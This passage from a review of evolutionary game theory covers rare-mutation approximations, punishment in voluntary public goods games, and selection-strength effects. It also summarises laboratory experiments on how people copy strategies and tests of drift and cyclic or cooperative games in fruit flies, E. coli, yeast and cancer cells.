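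3. A lone cooperator among abstainers has nobody to play with and earns 1 like everyone else. The first change in its numbers eliminates it with probability 1/2. If it gains a second user instead, the two sometimes meet and earn 2 each, and from then on they are certain to win.

Takeovers in the opposite directions never happen. The population therefore cycles from cooperation to defection to abstention and back. Ending a period of abstention takes twice as many mutants as ending either of the others, so the population spends 1/4 of the time cooperating, 1/4 defecting and 1/2 abstaining. *Sanctions as honest signals*, which models a related game with a fund for punishing defectors, gives the same reason for the abundance of abstainers in its simulations.

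Hauert and colleagues used the Moran process with moderate selection, w ≈ 0.25. At this strength, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 8%, a lone abstainer takes over defectors with probability 25%, and a lone cooperator takes over abstainers with probability 7%. The time the population spends in each state is inversely proportional to the probability of leaving it, so it spends 39% of the time in cooperation, 13% in defection and 48% in abstention.

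They then added punishers, who contribute like cooperators and also pay 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on each defector in their group. The long-run shares became 72% punishers, 14% cooperators, 9% abstainers and 5% defectors. Defectors cannot invade punishers. Cooperators can, but only by random drift, because the two strategies earn the same when there are no defectors to punish. A lone cooperator therefore takes over only once in a hundred attempts. With very strong selection, the long-run share of punishers is (N + 2)/(N + 8), or 94% in a population of 100.

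Without the option to abstain, the population consists of defectors practically 100% of the time, with or without punishers. A lone punisher among defectors pays to fine all of them and earns less than any of them. Among abstainers, it has no one to punish and earns the same as they do. Abstainers therefore make punishment possible, even though the population consists of abstainers only 9% of the time. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* also stresses this point.

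When punishers also fined abstainers, the punishers' share fell from 72% to 40%, because a lone punisher in a population of abstainers now had costs from the start. Fining cooperators who did not punish made little difference, because cooperators, punishers and defectors are seldom present together when mutation is rare. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* treats the option to abstain as one possible origin of punishment and notes that the question is still debated.

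### How rare mutation has to be

The population is mixed while an invasion lasts. Mutants appear about every 1/μ time steps, so if an invasion lasts t_1 time steps on average, the population is mixed for a fraction of about μ·t_1 of the time. Without selection, t_1 in the copying processes is 2N·H(N − 1), which is 1,035 time steps for 100 individuals. Keeping the mixed fraction below 1% then requires a mutation rate of about one in 100,000, or one mutation per thousand generations.

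Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, turned this kind of estimate into a theorem for two strategies. They measured the error of the chain by adding up the differences between its shares of time and the exact ones over all compositions, and halving the sum. The result is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they do not overlap at all. In dominance and coordination games, the error is small if μ is small compared with

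1 / (N ln N).

Earlier authors used the stricter rule that μN² should be much less than 1. The new bound holds for the Fermi process at any fixed selection intensity, for other smooth copying rules, and for the Moran process.

In coexistence games the two strategies stay together for a time that grows exponentially with N, and the next mutant must not arrive before that ends. Wu and colleagues found that μ has to be below a quantity of order

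e^(−N) / √N.

Taken literally, the formula gives a mutation rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 individuals, but it leaves out a constant in the exponent that depends on the payoffs and the selection intensity. For the coexistence game in the earlier table, with β = 1, an invasion lasts 40 billion generations on average. Keeping the mixed share below 1% therefore requires a mutation rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one mutation in the whole population every four trillion generations. The shortcut is useless for such a game unless the population is small or selection is weak. If N·β is around 1, the exponential disappears and a mutation rate of 1/(N ln N) is low enough for coexistence games too.

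Even when the total error is small, the error for a rare strategy can be large relative to that strategy's share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 individuals, the chain predicts that the population consists of cooperators 0.12% of the time. This leaves out the few cooperators that mutation maintains among the defectors, which have an average share of about μ/0.034. At μ = 0.00004, that share is already as large as the 0.12% that the chain predicts.

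Wu and colleagues could not prove a bound for three or more strategies, but they conjectured that 1/(N ln N) still works if no group of strategies has a stable mixture. Each pair of strategies in the voluntary public goods game without punishers meets this condition. In simulations by Hauert and colleagues, which included punishers, the approximation held up to mutation rates of about 1/N. In the compulsory game, however, frequent mutation changes the outcome. New defectors keep appearing, so cooperators who leave the punishing to others no longer escape the consequences, and punishers prevail. In the fund model, *Sanctions as honest signals* reports that very strong selection led almost at once to a stable mixture of two strategies, which a list of uniform states cannot describe.

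The chain is still standard. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that genetic mutation is rare relative to selection and drift. That is a reasonable defence for genes in small populations but a weak one for human behaviour, because people try strategies at random far more often than genes mutate.

### Rankings that change with the strength of selection

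In pairwise games with two strategies, the long-run ranking is robust. Under the linear and Fermi rules, selection intensity does not affect which strategy's newcomers are more likely to take over a population of the other, and Antal and colleagues proved that this strategy is also more common at every mutation rate. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that this robustness does not extend to games with more than two strategies or more than two players.

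Three strategies with simple payoffs are enough to see why:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earns | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B earns | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C earns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only two strategies are present, A earns about 1 more than either of the others, and B earns 5 more than C. For 100 individuals under the Fermi process, the chain gives:

| Selection intensity β | A | B | C |
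|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When selection is weak, all three strategies appear often, and a strategy's rank depends on the sum of its advantages over the others. B comes first because it does so well against C. When selection is strong, C almost disappears, so B gains few new users from it, and A comes first because of its small advantage over B.

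*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* draws payoffs at random to estimate how often the ranking of strategies changes as selection gets stronger. It changes at least once in about a quarter of three-strategy games, and this proportion rises quickly with the number of strategies. Even when the rankings at the weak and strong limits agree, other rankings can occur in between. In a compulsory public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, punishers rank first at weak selection and defectors at moderate selection. Many results about cooperation assume weak selection, so for games with several strategies they need a separate calculation before they can be trusted at other intensities.

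With two strategies and three players, the copying rule affects which strategy leads. Under the Fermi process, the ratio ρ_B/ρ_A is the exponential of −β times the sum of all payoff differences, so the same strategy leads at every β. With a similar S-shaped curve in place of the Fermi curve, the ranking can flip as β increases, because the ranking under strong selection depends on the far ends of the curve, where the two curves differ.

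### Reproduction, copying and self-examination

The choice of rule can matter even more when players differ. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) studied a public goods game played by the whole population, in which players may have different amounts to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by r and divides them equally among all players, so a defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same population. They proved that if mutation favours neither strategy, cooperators make up at most half of the population in the long run under both the Moran and the Fermi process.

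The proof compares the real process with one in which everybody earns the same. Equalising payoffs can only help cooperators, since they earn less in the real process. With equal payoffs the two strategies are interchangeable, so cooperators make up half the population on average. Their average share in the real process therefore cannot exceed one half.

The limit applies even when r is larger than the number of players. Each player would then gain by cooperating, because their share of the multiplied contribution is larger than the contribution itself. But the contribution also raises everyone else's payoff, and individuals who compare payoffs see only that defectors earn more.

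Foster and colleagues contrast this with introspection dynamics, in which players compare their payoff with what they would earn after switching strategies. The table covers eight players who each contribute 1 or nothing, with rare mutation and a selection intensity of 0.5 in all three processes.

| Multiplier r | Moran | Fermi | Introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7% cooperation | 2.9% | 44% |
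| 12 | 18.6% | 2.9% | 56% |

Under the Fermi copying process, r has no effect because everyone receives the same share of the pot, which cancels out of every payoff difference. Under the Moran reproduction process, a larger r raises everyone's fitness, so the cooperators' fixed cost becomes a smaller fraction of the total. The cooperators' long-run share does not exceed one half under either process.

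Foster and colleagues computed results for 28,000 parameter settings under each of these two processes, with two to eight players, and no result exceeded one half. Under introspection, the result exceeded one half in 90% of the settings with r above the number of players. Their simulations with up to 100 players showed the same pattern.

The result depends on the whole population sharing one pot. In a large population that plays in small random groups, a multiplier above the group size lets cooperators earn more than defectors on average, and the limit no longer applies.

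## Experiments on how people copy one another

In the public goods game of Foster and colleagues, cooperators can hold a majority only if players examine their own alternatives instead of copying others. To find out which rule people follow, experimenters pay volunteers to play a game repeatedly, record what each player can see, and measure how often players switch strategies at each payoff difference.

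### A Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) ran the experiment closest to the models, reported in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They recruited 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into groups of 16. Each group occupied a 4 × 4 grid with joined edges, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, players made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all four neighbours. Cooperation cost the player 0.10 euros per neighbour and gave that neighbour 0.30 euros. Each player also received an extra 0.10 euros per game to avoid losses. After each round, players saw their own payoff and the choices and payoffs of their neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten they changed every round.

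The groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions to keep or change a choice. For each decision, Traulsen and colleagues compared the player with the highest-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice. They fitted the Fermi curve to the probability of switching, which rose with the payoff difference between the two, at a selection intensity of β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro. The largest possible difference was 1.60 euros, so a linear rule with the same slope would need w = 0.96, almost its maximum. Selection this strong is well outside the range where the weak-selection formulas are reliable.

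The fit is poorer than it appears from the single number, because defectors switched strategy less readily than cooperators. When the two groups are fitted with separate curves, a cooperator whose best defecting neighbour earned 0.40 euros more switched with probability 59%, and a defector whose best cooperating neighbour earned 0.40 euros less switched with probability 23%. These probabilities add up to 82%, whereas under the Fermi rule they would add up to 100%.

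Players also switched when no neighbour had a different strategy to copy. Cooperators surrounded by four cooperators defected in the next round 28% of the time (only 45 cases), and defectors surrounded by four defectors cooperated 25% of the time (1,400 cases). In the models, such switches are mutations. For 16 individuals, the critical mutation rate without selection is about 3%, and the shortcut for rare mutation works only at rates well below 2%. The measured rate is about ten times too high for the shortcut, though the comparison is rough because the students sat on a grid and all revised at once.

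The formula that Traulsen and colleagues give for the complete switching rule seems to count these spontaneous switches twice, because it adds them to the two separate curves, which already include them. For the defector in the example above, the formula gives 43% instead of 23%. Simulations of the measured behaviour should use the curves alone when a player has a neighbour with a different choice.

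In a cruder model, players either copy the neighbour with the highest payoff or choose at random. At the start, 62% of choices agreed with copying the best neighbour. Someone who picks at random between two options agrees with the best neighbour half the time, so in this model the 38% disagreement means that 76% of choices were random and only 24% were imitation. The disagreement shrank by about 4% per round, to 15% in round 25, when imitation would account for 70% of choices. Simulations with these numbers reproduced the group's overall level of cooperation, which started at 70% and declined.

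They also reproduced the result, which had surprised theorists, that students cooperated equally often with fixed and with changing neighbours. In models without exploration, cooperators with fixed neighbours form clusters that protect them from defectors, but the students formed no stable clusters because random choices kept breaking them up.

### Imitation or coincidence

If there are only two options and one usually pays more, a player can appear to imitate without looking at anyone. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from the same 400 students with this in mind in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Defection was almost always the best-paid choice in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason counted as an imitator. The share of apparent imitation was nearly identical to the share of defection.

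To estimate how much apparent imitation could arise by chance, the researchers kept each player's choices and shuffled the neighbours 10,000 times. Apparent imitation was only slightly more common in the original data than in the shuffled data, but the difference was statistically significant. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports an earlier experiment on a 13 × 13 grid, in which the rate of apparent imitation was over 70% but did not significantly exceed the rate in shuffled data. In simulations on the same grid where players copied their best neighbour, cooperation either vanished or became almost universal, and never settled at the level observed in the experiment.

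The rival explanation is moody conditional cooperation, in which players' choices don't depend on payoffs. Players who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours cooperated. Players who have just defected are no more likely to cooperate when many neighbours do, and in the data from the 400 students they were less likely. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) classified most players in a large experiment as moody conditional cooperators, and smaller groups as mostly defecting or mostly cooperating. In simulations with this mixture of players, the network made no difference to cooperation.

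The two explanations are hard to tell apart by observation, because a player's payoff depends on how many neighbours cooperate. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, separated them by hiding payoffs. They had 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds on the same 4 × 4 grid without knowing how many rounds there would be. Cooperation cost one point per neighbour and gave that neighbour five, at 0.02 euros a point. Eighty participants saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and 64 saw only the choices. The fitted curves give these probabilities of switching:

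| Neighbours' payoff minus own | Earnings hidden | Earnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 24% | 18% |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| +10 points | 35% | 44% |

Showing players others' earnings made the curve about two and a half times as steep, which is the best evidence from a Prisoner's Dilemma that people respond to the success of others. But the curve also rises when earnings are hidden, because players who have just earned little change their choice more often whether or not they can see that others did better. About two fifths of the slope in the groups that saw earnings would therefore have appeared without any comparison. The experiment with 400 students had no group with hidden earnings, so its β of 1.20 probably overstates how strongly people respond to their neighbours' payoffs.

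The two slopes are similar on a common scale. Multiplied by the largest possible payoff difference, the slope is 1.9 in the German experiment and 1.5 in the Brussels groups that saw earnings.

Grujić and Lenaerts treated every decision as an independent data point, although the decisions came from nine groups whose members reacted to one another for 50 rounds, so their tests understate the uncertainty. They also note that a player who sees a neighbour earning more may defect out of annoyance rather than because defection looks profitable. The effect did not show in the overall results. In both treatments, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30%, and the distributions of earnings did not differ significantly.

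An older experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no sign of imitation, but it compared players who saw each neighbour's payoff with players who saw the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Both groups could imitate success, so the lack of a difference between them is only weak evidence against imitation.

### Copying rivals and copying people in the same position

Most models let individuals copy the people they play against. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2007, showed that whether they do so matters a great deal. In the experiment, 162 participants in Bonn played 60 rounds of a market game in groups of three, which the computer formed anew each round from a fixed set of nine people. Players kept one of three roles throughout. Each player chose one of five output levels, labelled a to e from lowest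 to highest, and nobody knew the payoff table.

After each round, some players saw the choices and profits of their two rivals. Others saw those of the two players with the same role in other groups, and a third set saw both.

Suppose that all three firms choose c and earn 900 points each. If one of them raises its output to e, the price falls, and it earns 800 while its rivals earn 600. It earns less than before, but it is now the most successful firm in its market. Rivals who copy success will switch to e too, until everyone chooses e and earns nothing. Players who instead watch the same role in other markets see that e earns 800 and c earns 900, so they don't copy e. The same effect explains why it mattered so much in Hauert and Miȩkisz's calculations that rivals play each other. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of rules that never copy a worse result, whom people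 copy matters more than the details of how they copy.

The average profits over the last 30 rounds were in the predicted order, but they differed less than predicted:

| Players see | Average profit | Simulated imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 605 | 205 |
| Both | 691 | 591 |
| Same role in other groups | 805 | 855 |

The simulated players copied the best result they saw 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The people who watched their rivals did not come nearly as close to ruining the market as the simulated players did.

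Apesteguia and colleagues ran regressions with the same linear form as the linear copying rule. Every 100 points of difference between the best observed profit and a player's own raised the probability of changing output by 4.8 percentage points when players saw their rivals, and by 1.0 when they saw players in the same role in other groups. Among players who did change, the same difference raised the probability of adopting the best observed choice by 5.5 percentage points when they saw rivals and 2.5 when they saw players in their own role. People therefore copied direct competitors more readily than players in their own role. They had more reason to do the reverse, because they did not know that all three roles had the same payoffs.

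One result contradicts both the linear and the Fermi rule, which depend only on the payoff difference. At a given payoff difference, players who earned more were less likely to change, by 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points per 100 points of their own profit when they saw only one kind of information. People seem to decide whether to change partly by whether they are satisfied, and then use the payoff difference to decide what to change to. Payoffs explain only 1% to 8% of the variation between decisions in either step.

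Players switched to an observed choice that had done worse than their own in 8.3% of decisions, compared with the 16% that random play with the same overall frequencies would have produced. People thus sometimes copy worse strategies, as the linear and Fermi rules assume, but less often than they would by chance. In 27% to 42% of decisions, depending on the information available, players tried an output that nobody they could see had used. About a tenth of players acted like pure imitators in more than 80% of their decisions, while some did no better than a random device. Of the 54 players who saw only their rivals, 39 said afterwards that the rivals' payoffs had influenced them, which means that much of the copying was deliberate.

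### Rock-Paper-Scissors in the laboratory

Copying rules measured in experiments could be roughly right and still give wrong predictions for a population. Rock-Paper-Scissors is a good test because the theory of copying predicts that the shares of the three strategies cycle in a particular direction, while classical game theory predicts only that people mix them unpredictably.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock--Paper--Scissors Population Game*, let groups of eight play in continuous time. Each player faced the whole group at every moment, and a coloured map on the screen showed what every possible mixture of the three strategies would currently earn. When players could change their mixture only slowly, the composition of the group went through clear cycles, whose size, speed and direction agreed with standard learning models. When players could change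 instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic.

In the control sessions, where everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds, Cason and colleagues found weak cycles or none. They counted cycles by drawing a line, or "tripwire", from the balance point to the edge of the triangle and comparing how often the group's composition crossed it in each direction. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrected two mathematical mistakes in this procedure, moved the line through the whole triangle, and found significant cycles in all the control sessions too.

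Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had groups of six play 300 rounds against randomly drawn opponents and observed persistent cycles. They explained the cycles without copying, by proposing that each player's next choice depends on whether he or she has just won, lost or tied. A model using the measured probabilities of these responses reproduced the cycles without further adjustment. Cycles are therefore good evidence against fully random play but poor evidence for imitation, since several kinds of learning produce them.

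Theory predicts that a group will stay closer to equal shares of each strategy when a win gains more than a loss costs. Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, compared three versions of the game with different rewards for winning. The classical equilibrium is one third of each strategy in all three, so it gives no reason to expect a difference. Play was far from equal shares in the version where evolutionary theory predicts that this equilibrium is unstable. Cason and colleagues found that average play was fairly close to the classical equilibrium, but some regularities fitted better with the average over the cycle that learning players approach when the equilibrium is unstable.

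These groups are too small to test the finite-population results for the same game. Under the local update process, a population drifts inward only above a critical size, which is at least 21 even at full selection and with no penalty for losing. A group of eight should drift outward on average whatever the payoffs. Without mutation, it should also lose one of the three strategies after about 35 copying events, or four per person. People never lose a strategy permanently, because everyone knows all three and can return to a missing one at any time. The inward and outward tendencies that Hoffman and colleagues observed must therefore come from selection and exploration together.

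### A race between technology developers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, compared behaviour with the long-run distribution of a Fermi process. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against one opponent, both acting as companies developing a technology. In every round, the two chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward by one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100 units, while the choices themselves paid at most 2.4 per round. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that had been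 Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either.

The model has 100 individuals and four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Individuals copy one another's strategies by the Fermi rule, which compares their payoffs from whole races, and sometimes mutate.

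With β = 2, the model does not fit the experiment, because payoffs differ by tens of units and copying becomes almost deterministic. In the model, nearly all choices are Unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 60%, and almost none are above that. In the experiment, more than half were still Unsafe at 90%. The best fit, with β = 0.01 and a mutation rate of 5%, has the right order, with the most Unsafe choices at 10% and little difference between the two higher risks. Fernández Domingos and Han call this weak selection, but the payoffs are large enough to make it fairly strong. At a maximum risk of 10%, a player who is always Unsafe earns about 109 against a player who is always Safe, who earns 5, so the Safe player copies the Unsafe one with a probability of 74%.

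The good fit is weak support for the copying rule. Because the four strategies are mirror images of one another, a population that chose among them at random would make Unsafe choices 50% of the time, and the observed rates are only 6 to 14 points higher. The contrast that the model captures is also the least secure part of the data. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two treatments. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, they found no significant difference between treatments from the second round on. Finally, each participant saw only one opponent in one race, so the experiment shows how people react to a rival's moves rather than how they copy strategies from a population, which is what the model's Fermi rule describes.

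Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for significance.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. In the fullest regression, being behind raised the probability of an Unsafe choice when both players had just chosen Safe. But among players whose own last choice was Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

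### Short sessions and hidden strategies

These experiments measure switching well, because each round records every player's decision under known payoffs and information, and a few hundred people produce thousands of observations. They are much less suited to studying takeover. Under the copying processes, a neutral strategy that takes over a population of 16 needs about 30 generations on average, while the German students played 25 rounds, with everyone revising once per round. Even a favoured strategy could not have kept the whole group, because a quarter of the players whose neighbours all used the same strategy as they did switched away from it every round.

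This could change in longer sessions. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the German experiment, limits the conclusion that exploration prevents cooperation among neighbours to "experimentally accessible time spans". If the share of choices inconsistent with imitation had kept shrinking by 4% per round, it would have reached 2% after about 75 rounds, and takeovers would have become possible. The decline may well not continue, since in the 50-round experiment in Brussels, choices became less variable over time only in the groups that saw earnings.

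Another problem is that players can see what others do but not why. In the models, individuals copy complete rules of behaviour, but in most of these experiments researchers can record only single actions. If a moody conditional cooperator defects after a bad round, the data show a switch of strategy even though the player has followed the same rule throughout. Such false switches probably account for some of the measured mutation and some of the measured imitation.

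Newer work tends to assume a learning rule and check its consequences instead of measuring the rule. The 2026 race experiment assumes the Fermi rule, and *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* uses introspection partly because it is easier to simulate. Neither estimates how likely a person is to copy another at a given payoff difference, so the best measurements of that probability are still those from Germany and Brussels, both from grids of 16 players.

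## Tests in microbes and other organisms

Experiments with flies and microbes avoid two problems of the experiments with people. The strategies are genetic, so a researcher can tell which one each individual uses, and generations are so short that a strategy can die out for good within weeks or months. But researchers can't simply set the payoffs and usually have to infer them from how fast each type grows.

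### Random drift in fruit flies

Peter Buri, a student of the geneticist Sewall Wright, published the classic test of random drift in 1956. Its first series, described in Stratton's *Genetics of Small Populations* (2008), followed 107 populations of eight male and eight female fruit flies. Every fly initially carried one copy of each of two variants of an eye-colour gene. Flies with two copies of one variant had white eyes, flies with two copies of the other had bright red eyes, and flies with one of each had light orange eyes, so Buri could count the variants by looking at the flies. In each generation he took eight males and eight females as parents of the next. To check that the gene was neutral, he also kept populations of 1,000 to 2,000 flies for several weeks and found no trend in the variants' shares.

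In the models' terms, each population consisted of 32 gene copies with equal payoffs. After one generation, the number of copies of the red-eye variant ranged from 7 to 22 across populations. Some populations had lost one variant or the other by generation 10, and many more had by generation 19, when the experiment ended.

The rate at which mixed flies disappear can also be predicted. The two gene copies in a fly have a 1/32 chance of descending from the same parental copy, in which case they match. In theory, the share of mixed flies should therefore fall by 1/32 of its value each generation, from 50% in generation 1 to 28% in generation 19. In Buri's populations it fell to 18%. Stratton calculated that an idealised population of 9.2 flies would lose its mixed flies that fast, so 9.2 is the effective population size of Buri's populations.

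Rogers (2024), in *How Drift Affects Heterozygosity*, fitted both of Buri's series and found that the first behaved like a population with 18 gene copies and the second like one with 23, or 11.5 flies. Rogers also compared the theory with the spread of the shares among populations, but this is hardly a separate test, because the variance of the shares is 0.25 minus half the frequency of mixed flies if the average share stays at one half and mating is random.

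A single effective population size fits the first series only roughly. In Stratton's table, 35% of flies are mixed in generation 10, which implies an effective size of about 13 up to that generation and about 7 afterwards. Chance variation among the 107 populations may explain some of this difference.

The predicted loss of diversity also depends on the model. Without selection, the local update process with 32 individuals loses diversity at the same rate as the standard theory, 1/32 per generation. The Moran process loses it twice as fast because numbers of offspring vary about twice as much. It would leave 16% mixed flies, which is closer to the observed 18% than the standard prediction of 28%. Data on drift alone therefore can't distinguish a small population from one in which reproduction is very uneven.

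Longer experiments can test which model of drift fits best, as well as how fast drift acts. *Evaluating genetic drift in time-series evolutionary analysis* (2016) applied two models to genomic data from evolving fruit flies. The Wright–Fisher process, which replaces the whole population each generation, fitted better than a bell-curve approximation. On simulated data, however, telling the two apart sometimes took 300 generations or more, and Buri's experiment ran for only 19.

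### Why sixteen flies behaved like nine

The ideal population has no sexes, and only luck makes some parents more successful than others. Real flies need a mother and a father, and some have far more offspring than others. Stratton gives a formula for the second effect:

N_e ≈ (4N − 2) / (v + 2),

where N_e is the effective size, N the head count and v the variance in the number of offspring. Luck alone gives a v of about 2. To reduce 16 flies to 9.2, v would have to be 4.7. Alternatively, the same reduction would follow if all eight females bred but only about three of the eight males did. Stratton notes that the precise cause in Buri's flies is unknown.

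Crowding can make the gap much larger. Nozawa (1970), in *Estimation of the effective size in D. experimental populations*, put between one and fifty pairs of flies into small culture bottles and measured how much the frequency of a marker gene changed in one generation. Combining the separate estimates for females and males gives these effective sizes:

| Flies in the bottle | Effective population size |
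|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 14 |
| 100 | 15 |

Beyond about twenty flies, adding more did not increase the effective population size. Nozawa suggested that the bottle's volume, its surface or the food supply sets this limit. Earlier experiments, including Buri's, had put the effective size at 56% to 83% of the actual number of flies.

For a neutral gene, the difference only changes takeover times in proportion to population size. For a coexistence game, the effect is much larger. In the example from the section on takeover times, if 100 individuals drifted like a population of 57, as Buri's first series suggests, they would keep both strategies for about two million generations instead of 65 billion.

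### Three strains of bacteria

Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* produce colicin, a toxin that kills other strains. Producers grow more slowly because they carry extra genes and a cell has to burst to release the toxin. Resistant strains avoid these burdens, but the changes that protect them also reduce their uptake of nutrients. Producers therefore kill sensitive bacteria, sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones, and resistant ones outgrow producers, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

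Benjamin Kerr and three co-workers tested in 2002 whether the three strains can coexist. They grew them together in three environments, with three replicates of each:

- In shaken flasks, every cell could meet every other. Once a day, the researchers moved a small sample to fresh liquid.
- On static plates, the bacteria grew on a solid surface. Each day the researchers pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the spatial pattern.
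- On mixed plates, they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

On the static plates, all three strains remained common for the whole week, about 66 generations, and photographs showed patches of one strain advancing into patches of another. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, the sensitive strain and the producers both fell below the detection limit, leaving only the resistant strain. Because the mixed plates gave the same result as the flasks, the difference between growing in liquid and growing on a solid surface does not explain why the outcomes differed.

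The theory predicts this ending when a cycle spirals outward, but chance contributed little to it here. Each daily transfer carried tens of millions of cells, far above the critical population sizes of hundreds or thousands in simulations of cyclic games. In liquid, the resistant strain grew 1.9 times as fast as the producers. The flask cultures had to grow 675-fold a day to make up for dilution, so once resistant cells were common, the ratio of producers to resistant cells fell by a factor of about 22 per day. If the two strains started in equal numbers, selection alone would reduce the producers to one in fifty million within six days. The experiment therefore tests the direction of selection and the effect of mixing, but not how long chance takes to end a cycle.

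The accompanying simulation shows why mixing hurts the producers. When a position is updated, a producer there dies with probability 1/3, while a sensitive cell dies with probability 1/4 plus 3/4 of the share of producers among the surrounding positions. In a mixed population, the toxin therefore gives producers an advantage only when they occupy more than a ninth of all positions, so a few producers among sensitive cells are at a disadvantage, as in a coordination game. On a surface, each cell has eight neighbours, so a single producer among them makes up an eighth, which is just enough. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, gives the same explanation for natural colonies, in which producers can clear the space around them and then occupy it.

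Two later studies examined which strain wins. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three engineered strains, each of which makes a different toxin and is immune to the toxin of the strain it attacks. The strain with the weakest toxin came to dominate. It kills fewer of its victims, and in a cycle of three those victims attack the strain that threatens it. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, colonies of three strains grew outwards from a mixed drop. The possible outcomes depended on the starting ratios, the growth rates and the reach of the toxin, while noise from low cell numbers mattered little.

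### Yeast that shares its sugar

Kerr and co-workers had established by testing the strains in pairs that their bacteria formed a cycle. In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden studied a case in which the type of game was unknown. Baker's yeast can live on table sugar by producing an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars. A cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugar it makes, and the rest diffuses away to other cells, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on this line of work. Gore and co-workers built strains that don't make the enzyme and had them compete with producers. In most cases the two strains settled at a stable mixture, as in the Snowdrift game.

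With so little of the benefit going to the producer, one might expect a Prisoner's Dilemma. Diminishing returns can explain why it isn't one. Suppose, for illustration, that growth is proportional to the square root of the available sugar and that producing the enzyme costs 2% of the highest possible growth. If a share x of the cells are producers, then

- a producer grows at √(0.01 + 0.99x) − 0.02
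- a non-producer grows at √(0.99x).

A lone producer grows at 0.08 while the others don't grow at all, because even 1% of the sugar is valuable to a starving cell. When nearly everyone produces, the extra 1% adds only 0.005 to a producer's growth, which is less than the growth lost by producing. The two strains grow equally fast when 6% of the cells are producers. If growth were proportional to the sugar itself, producers would grow slower by 0.01 whatever their share of the population.

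In the same example, a standard two-player game would predict equal payoffs at 84% producers instead of 6%. Its payoff difference would follow a straight line from 0.08 at 0% producers to −0.015 at 100%. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* examined another way to protect producers, letting them keep more of what they make. In the example, raising the share they keep from 1% to 5% makes production the better strategy at any proportion of producers.

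### Payoffs measured in tumour cells

Researchers can measure payoffs directly by growing two types of cell together at many ratios. In 2019, Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues did this with lung cancer cells that were either sensitive or resistant to the drug alectinib. They measured how fast each type grew at each ratio and fitted a straight line to each type's growth rates. The ends of the two lines give the game's four payoffs. Without the drug, and without the connective-tissue cells that surround real tumours, the payoffs formed a coexistence game. Adding either the drug or the connective-tissue cells changed it to a game in which one type dominates.

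The straight lines are a simplifying assumption, and curves like the one in the yeast example would not fit them. Coggan and Page (2022), in *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of cancer models, knew of no living system in which the benefit of a shared product rises linearly with the number of producers. They expect an S-shaped curve instead. They also note that very few studies have quantified games among cancer cells and that none has explicitly identified a coordination game, so the one-third rule, which concerns such games, has not been tested in cancer cells.

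### Applying the copying models to organisms

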